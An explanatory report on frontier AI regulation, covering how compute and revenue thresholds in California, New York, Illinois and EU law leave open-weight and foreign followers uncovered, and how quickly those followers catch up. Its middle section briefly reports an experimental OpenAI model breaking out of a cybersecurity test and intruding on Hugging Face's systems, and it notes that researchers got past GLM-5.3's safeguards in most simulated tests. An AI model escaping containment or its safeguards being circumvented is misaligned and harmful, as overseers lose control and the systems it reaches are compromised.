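# Regulating the Leading AI Developers When Followers, Open-Weight Models and Foreign Firms Fall Outside the Rules

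## What does it mean to regulate the leaders while others escape?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws and agreements that place safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Several of these rules cover only a handful of companies, which lawmakers select by the amount of computation they use in training, by revenue or by name. Critics object that the rules miss firms just behind the leaders, firms abroad, and firms that publish models for anyone to download. They argue that these firms determine how cautious the industry is in practice, so strict duties on the leaders accomplish little.

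Two models from 2026 illustrate the problem. In April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws in software and build working attacks ("exploits") from them without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's testers worried most that the model could join separate weaknesses into a complete attack. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence for the research group Epoch AI and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development.

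Four months later the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the downloadable files for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication. It then published the model under the MIT licence, a standard permissive software licence, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Researchers at Anthropic tested the published model, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, like Mythos Preview, it was strong at building complete exploits on its own. In one test, which used known bugs in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview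 in 56, according to Anthropic figures cited in Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026).

Anthropic sells models that compete with Z.ai's, so outside test results are useful. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the firm's best result for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. This suggests Z.ai had roughly matched Mythos Preview, the restricted model from April, but not the best models of the autumn. Anthropic can still decide who uses Mythos Preview, while nobody can control who uses GLM-5.3 because it is openly available.

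### Basic terms

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer, or leader, is a firm that trains one of them. A follower reaches a capability after the leaders do, usually within months, and the delay is called the lag. These labels depend on the capability. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat its American rivals on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, but trailed two of them at turning flaws into exploits.

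A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users send their requests to the developer's servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. People often call these models "open source", but the term is imprecise because developers usually keep the training data and code private. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

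Some safeguards against misuse are built into the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. Developers also filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and ban users, but these measures work only while requests pass through the developer's servers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to control who has access, detect misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights also benefits users, who can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and keep using it without a provider changing or discontinuing it.

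Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein shapes, took about 10^20 FLOP, that the language model GPT-3 took roughly a thousand times as much, and that GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

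Such a threshold is only a rough proxy for danger, as the formal model in the same paper shows. In that model, the amount of compute a developer can buy with a given investment depends on the price performance of hardware, and the performance of the resulting AI model depends on that compute and the efficiency of the training algorithms. Hardware and algorithms both improve over time, so a fixed sum buys more performance each year (the "performance effect") and a fixed level of performance costs less (the "access effect"). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A follower may therefore reach a dangerous capability with less compute than the leader who reached it first, and stay under a threshold that applied to the leader. Further training of an old model can also add a great deal of capability. Z.ai wrote in its model card,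 *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base model as its predecessor, that every gain came from later training, and that cyber ability grew faster than the company had expected.

### The objection, premise by premise

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised the objection with Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. He argued that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion, and different evidence bears on each.

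1. Harm depends on the least careful developer able to cause it. The test is what rules on leaders achieve if followers escape them.
2. The rules bind only the leaders. That turns on which developers current rules cover, whether firms move or restructure to avoid them, and how far one government can reach foreign and open-weight developers.
3. Followers soon reach the same capability. The relevant facts are the length of the lag, how much followers depend on leaders for their progress, and whether followers would overtake leaders who slowed down.
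4. Followers are less careful than leaders. What becomes of safeguards after a developer publishes weights matters here, and so does the question of whether China would restrict its own developers.
5. Therefore, rules on the leaders change little.

The claim that followers are less careful needs some qualification, even for GLM-5.3. Z.ai delayed publication, set up tiered access for its security partners and warned the public about the model's abilities, none of which a reckless company would have done. But these precautions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploitation. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards switched on.

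The conclusion also does not follow from the premises alone, because "soon" and "little" are vague. Five months is a long time for repairing software, even though it is a short time for passing a law. The members of Project Glasswing used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Someone could accept all four premises and still think that a rule that gained five months had done a lot. The objection holds only if the extra time is worth little or nobody uses it.

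### Why the number of developers matters

Decision theory supports the idea that the least careful developer sets the level of harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied situations in which any one of several agents can take a step that affects all of them. For example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one grazier, Thomas Austin, to start a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland. He imported a dozen or two in 1859 and expected them to do little harm.

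In the paper's model, N agents consider an initiative whose true value to everyone is V\*. None of them knows V\*. Each forms an estimate equal to V\* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. If the initiative is in fact harmful, the chance that a given agent mistakes it for a good one is

p = 1 − F(−V\*)

and the chance that at least one of the N agents makes the mistake is

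P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If an action's true value is −1 and agents' estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and it tends to lie further above the true value as the number of agents grows.

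Suppose ten developers can make a dangerous release, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so. The chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If a rule reduces the three leaders' chance to zero but doesn't cover the other seven, the risk is still 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. A much weaker measure that halved the chance for all ten would reduce the risk further, to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. But before the followers catch up, when only the three leaders have the capability, the risk is about 27%, and the rule on leaders removes all of it.

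Each agent in the model wants the best for everyone, and its errors are unbiased. This makes the objection stronger than its usual version, because followers add to the total risk even if they are as careful as the leaders. Less careful followers would add more, but the argument doesn't require followers to be less careful.

The 65% figure assumes that developers decide independently, but real developers see many of the same test results and watch one another's releases. The chance of at least one dangerous release would be just 10% if all ten always decided alike, and 100% if their mistakes never coincided, because the ten 10% chances would add up. Shared evidence pulls the figure below 65%, and competition may push it back up, since a developer who sees a rival about to publish has a reason to hurry. Giving every developer the same 10% chance is also misleading. If nine developers had a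 1% chance each and the tenth had a 60% chance, the total would still be about 63%, but a perfect rule on the nine careful firms would reduce it only to 60%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should hold back more than their own judgment suggests, for instance by deferring to a majority vote or to existing law. This kind of collective restraint has worked before. American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar settled on guidelines in February 1975. National law is a weaker remedy when several countries have the capability. If every developer obeys its own government, states rather than firms decide whether an initiative goes ahead, and the state most optimistic about it is the most likely to allow it.

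The paper also concedes that history does not clearly favour conformity, since mavericks brought about much of what people now regard as progress. An essay in reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes this its main argument. Open-weight models offer a small example. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, investigated a break-in during the summer of 2026, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so its staff used Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the open-weight predecessor of GLM-5.3. The arithmetic above counts releases that are harmful on balance, and people disagree about which ones are.

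### Frontier risk and availability risk

The intruder at Hugging Face was an experimental OpenAI model that had broken out of a cybersecurity test. The incident is an example of frontier risk, which is harm that can come only from the most capable systems, wherever they are held. A powerful model held by a leading developer was enough to cause it, without published weights or a malicious user. (A weaker model might conceivably have done the same, which would make this a less clear example.) Availability risk is harm that depends on how many people can obtain a given capability. Vonk recounts that an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's own attention, and the model produced a web page that could read files off a visitor's computer. A single laboratory can report such a finding to the browser's makers, but widespread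 crime could follow if thousands of strangers had the same capability.

The objection is strongest against rules meant to limit availability risk. The number of people with a capability jumps when the first developer publishes weights that have it, and what other developers do then matters much less. Rules on leaders can delay that release but cannot prevent it. How much harm the release causes is a separate question. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, because more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3 there was little public sign of much change. By the end of October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it. Finding an exploit is one of several steps in a real attack, and defenders can use the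 same models. Pilz and colleagues expect defence to be harder in biotechnology, where even a better model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker one helped to design.

The objection is much weaker for harms that only the most capable systems can cause. Any developer able to cause such a harm is by definition one of the leaders, so a follower's carelessness does not matter until the follower catches up. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, developers with the largest compute budgets reach a dangerous capability first. By the time smaller developers can afford that capability, the large ones have reached a further one, so overseeing a few firms continues to cover new dangers where they first appear. Pilz and colleagues say only that such oversight addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

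One reason for that caution is that capabilities spread beyond the leading developers. In the spring of 2026, only a few closed developers had models that could build exploits autonomously, but by the autumn anyone with the hardware to run such a model could download one. Dangers that depend on a fixed level of ability will reach the followers after a lag, while dangers that depend on being ahead of everyone else, such as attacks that no other system can stop, stay with whoever leads. Theft can spread either kind sooner, because a spy who copies a leader's weights has a frontier system without having trained one.

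## Which developers do current rules cover, and would other triggers reach more?

Three American states and the European Union have laws for the developers of the most capable AI models, and coverage under all four laws depends on training compute. The American threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European threshold is ten times lower and does not depend on revenue.

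### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The act's text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

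Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its release date and intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must also not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

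Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and protect unreleased weights from theft. About every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The act sets no safety standard that a model must meet, so developers mostly have to meet commitments they wrote themselves.

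The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A company below the revenue threshold has duties under the act but faces no civil penalty for neglecting them, although its employees can still sue if it retaliates against whistleblowers.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's compute and revenue thresholds but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and this heavily amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must also disclose their major owners and help fund the office that supervises them. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

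Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further than the other two laws by requiring an annual independent audit. The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to file disclosures from January 2027, and to publish frameworks and hire auditors from January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The three laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a common state-level model.

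None of these laws exempts open-weight models. Each defines deployment as making a model available for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing its weights. But a company that adapts someone else's open-weight model appears to fall outside the California and New York definitions of a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the act scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers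 to begin a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The act also partly exempts open-source models. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the developer of an open-weight model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the same duties as the developer of a closed one.

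The Commission has more discretion to cover followers than the American states do. It can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results, autonomy and the number of users, and it can change the threshold without a new law. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model also counts as a provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the original's training compute, though most fine-tuning uses far less.

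### The White House Accord and federal proposals

The United States has no comparable federal law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

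- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

On paper, the accord's outside audit and board committee go beyond California's requirements. But the accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) explains in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it refers only vaguely to possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start". It also has narrower coverage than any of the laws. Amazon, Microsoft and all foreign developers did not sign, and Nvidia is better known for selling chips than for training frontier models.

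Several proposals in Congress would replace the state laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would override them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would also override them, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). These were still proposals when the companies signed the accord. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal law could leave even the leading developers with fewer duties than they have now.

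### Nine developers against the lines

Few developers publish their training compute, but outsiders can estimate it when a company discloses a model's size and the amount of text it learned from. The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters in use at any one time, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training corrects it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of such estimates, has a nearly identical figure.

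The table applies the same formula to the other Chinese models. Meta published its own figure for Llama, and the figures for OpenAI and Mistral are Epoch AI's estimates. The table includes models with a usable estimate, which are not the companies' newest. The revenue column covers 2025, the year that counts for duties in 2026.

| Developer | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above EU line (10^25)? | Above state line (10^26)? | Revenue above $500 million? |
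|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | Above 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Current models | Not published | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No; newer models unknown | Yes |
| Amazon | Current models | Not published | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No; newer models unknown | Probably not |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10^24 | No; newer models unknown | No; newer models unknown | Yes |
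| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | No; newer models unknown | No; newer models unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No; newer models unknown | No; newer models unknown | Unknown |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | No; later versions unknown | No; later versions unknown | No |

The entry for Anthropic rests partly on the company's own conduct, since it published a compliance framework under SB 53 in December 2025.

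All four Chinese models fall below both the European and American compute thresholds. A successor to DeepSeek-V3 would need about 30 times as much compute to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is an especially awkward case for the laws because it came close to Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. If it shares GLM-5's base model, its later training would have to use about half as much compute as the base model's training to cross the European threshold, and nearly 14 times as much to cross the American one. Even if a Chinese model crossed a threshold, a government might still be unable to enforce its rules against the company.

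The affiliate rule matters most for developers that earn little themselves. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. In 2025 xAI earned far less from its models than OpenAI did, but it belonged to the same group as the social network X, whose revenue was well above $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so xAI counts as a large frontier developer. DeepSeek could also count as one if it trained a large enough model, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose revenue would count towards the $500 million threshold.

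Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot. The state laws do not define control, so it isn't obvious whether a minority stake of that size would make the two companies affiliates.

### Why the drafters kept coverage narrow

California's legislators deliberately left followers out of SB 53 for the time being, but expected to revisit that choice. In the findings at the start of the bill, they cited a need to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

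The bill was broader at first. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists the changes the bill's sponsors made to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute line. They dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, which Illinois later revived in its own law. They removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, and these will take effect only if the legislature passes them.

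New York dropped a test aimed more directly at followers. The original RAISE Act counted a smaller model as a frontier model if its developer had made it by distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) and had spent more than $5 million on compute. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes, however, that the duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million, far short of that total. The clause would have stopped a large company from avoiding the law by distilling its own models, but most small followers would still have been exempt. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced the $100 million spending test with California's revenue threshold.

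Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the fullest defence of compute as a trigger in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities, and therefore with its potential for harm. A developer can calculate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it against records of hardware use. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts developers without large budgets. Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, without claiming that it measures danger well. Tests and other evidence should then decide what a developer has to do.

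### What a fixed compute line misses

The state laws use compute as more than a first filter, because a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP never receives a closer examination, however capable it is. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, increasingly capable models can stay below that threshold.

A developer can also improve results by using more compute at inference, when the model answers a question, but this compute doesn't count towards the training-compute thresholds. Models that reason at length before answering use more compute this way, as do systems that run many copies of a model on one problem. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier and was weaker on most tests. Ranking the two by training compute would therefore probably put the weaker model first.

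A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year as training budgets grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (90% confidence intervals). Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and about two a month had crossed that threshold during 2024. At that pace, the total would reach about 114 by the end of 2028, near the bottom of the forecast range. Reaching the middle of the range would require models to cross the threshold at a faster rate, as Kumar and Manning expect.

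Whether this growth is a fault depends on the purpose of the rule. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents it as part of the law's design, since the law can cover more models without being amended. Someone worried about followers might welcome it too, because companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek could come into scope by training larger models. A newcomer with little revenue has only the lighter duties if it crosses the American threshold, but if it crosses the European one, it has all the duties that apply to systemic-risk models unless it persuades the Commission otherwise.

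### The charge that rules entrench incumbents

Critics also say safety rules protect the leading companies. A fixed cost such as an audit is small for a company with billions in revenue, but a new company may not be able to afford it. In October 2025, David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve its own interests. Amodei replied that month that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

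The evidence from SB 53 is mixed. Anthropic supported the bill, which fits the charge, but two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The final law also puts nearly all of its costs on large companies, which gives startups a small advantage, at least until they pass the revenue threshold.

A rule that exempts small developers can't do much to entrench the leaders, but it leaves followers outside its requirements. Extending the rule to followers would narrow that gap but strengthen the charge of entrenchment. The alternatives to the current triggers differ mainly in how they make this trade-off.

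### Lower and moving compute lines

Lowering the American compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would add Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.1 405B, but none of the four Chinese models in the table. To include Kimi K2, a legislature would have to set the threshold below 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That threshold would also cover Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model that two Swiss universities and a national computing centre released in 2025. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and was far from the frontier. If the revenue threshold stayed in place, small developers would have to publish basic reports and report incidents. Without it, they would need full frameworks and, in Illinois, yearly audits, and the charge that the rules entrench incumbents would be much stronger.

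Some proposals would change the threshold over time. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and their median forecast was 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028. This threshold rises with the largest run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as Grok 4's did, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, above every model in the table with a specific figure. Small companies would pay nothing to comply, but the rule would cover hardly any followers.

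A compute threshold could instead fall as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears at 10^26 FLOP and the compute needed to reproduce it halves every year. To keep covering that capability, the threshold would have to drop to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP after three years. It would steadily cover more followers and impose more costs on smaller firms, eventually reaching university laboratories and startups.

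No single compute threshold can suit both frontier risk and availability risk. A rising threshold suits frontier risk because it continues to cover only the leading developers. For availability risk, a falling threshold is better because it tracks a fixed capability as it spreads.

### Triggers based on the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), propose regulating companies instead of individual models. The trigger would be a feature of the business, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development. They argue that many risks come from how a company works, including how it protects its weights and what it does with models it never releases. A rule tied to the company would still apply if it switched from large training runs to heavy use of inference.

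The state laws already apply part of this idea through their revenue threshold, but revenue is a poor guide to research activity. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. Unlike a revenue trigger, a spending trigger could impose full duties on such a company. It might also cover large groups such as Alibaba, regardless of the size of any one model.

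Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would not extend the rules to inexpensive followers, so it does little to answer the objection that followers escape. They intend it to spare small firms, so the charge that it would entrench incumbents is weak, although any sharp threshold gives a company just below it a reason to stay there.

### Triggers based on use or on tested capability

A government can also regulate what people do with AI, regardless of who trained the model. Other parts of the EU's AI Act do this by setting requirements for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. Such rules would cover a bank whether it used a Chinese open-weight model or a closed American one. But they would not bring any follower under regulation as a developer, and the cost falls on businesses that use AI, many of them small. Those businesses may prefer a large supplier that can provide the paperwork,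 which would help incumbents in a different way. The rules also do little about the dangers in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, since using a downloaded model to attack a hospital is already illegal.

A trigger based on what a model can do would cover the followers that matter most here. If the trigger were the ability to build working exploits without help, GLM-5.3 would qualify regardless of its compute, and Apertus presumably would not. Small firms with harmless models would pay only for testing, but that could still be a serious expense because a convincing test for help with biological weapons requires specialists. Public testing by a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute would reduce this expense and the advantage it gives large companies.

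Capability tests have practical drawbacks as triggers. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. A capability test does badly on all of these. Its result comes only after training, too late for duties that apply during training, such as protecting the weights. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries, and a developer that wants to avoid the rules has little reason to try hard.

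Heim and Koessler's two-stage approach avoids some of these problems. Models above a low compute threshold would need testing, and the results would determine which developers have serious duties. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cover DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and GLM-5, and narrowly miss Kimi K2. Apertus would need testing too, but its developers would probably have no further duties. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold is the nearest existing equivalent, although the Commission has to choose each model itself and the act doesn't require every developer below the threshold to run the tests.

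## How quickly do followers match the leaders?

In 2026 the best open-weight models were usually two to seven months behind the best closed models. The lag was shorter on general tests than on hacking tests, and it depended on how researchers measured it. Nearly all the studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they provide little evidence about followers that keep their weights private.

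### How researchers measure a lag

A researcher chooses a test, or an index that combines many tests, and finds the dates when a leader's model and a follower's model first reached a given score. The lag is the time between the two dates.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the developer published the open-weight model's weights. It uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, because the index puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

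The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so an average over several months is longer than the lag on release days. Release-day lags also vary widely. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on December 1, 2026. Ergo was then the best American open-weight model, about three months behind the best Chinese one.

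### General tests

Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best models overall by an average of three months since January 2023. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis for January to May 2026, the average was four months. The second average covers only five months, so the increase may come from the timing of a few releases.

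For each day in the later period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the follower as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months under this lenient rule, and six months when Epoch AI required the follower's estimated score to be higher than the leader's. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with it under the strict rule but could count as level under the lenient one.

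Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at about 4.4 months, a similar figure from different data. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open-source software. Its report uses results from METR, an evaluation group that estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with 50% success. That length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means the leaders could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). It doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models. If both trends continued, the lag would disappear in about 11 months, but small differences between fitted trends are a weak basis for a forecast.

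Followers take longer to match the leaders on some skills. In September 2026, open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's research.

### Hacking tests

For its July 2026 analysis, AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 tasks in areas such as cryptography and attacks on websites. The tasks ranged from novice to expert level, and each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

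AISI also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and because a model can stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

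These results are the two ends of AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warned that the narrower gap did not show whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jumps of April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared.

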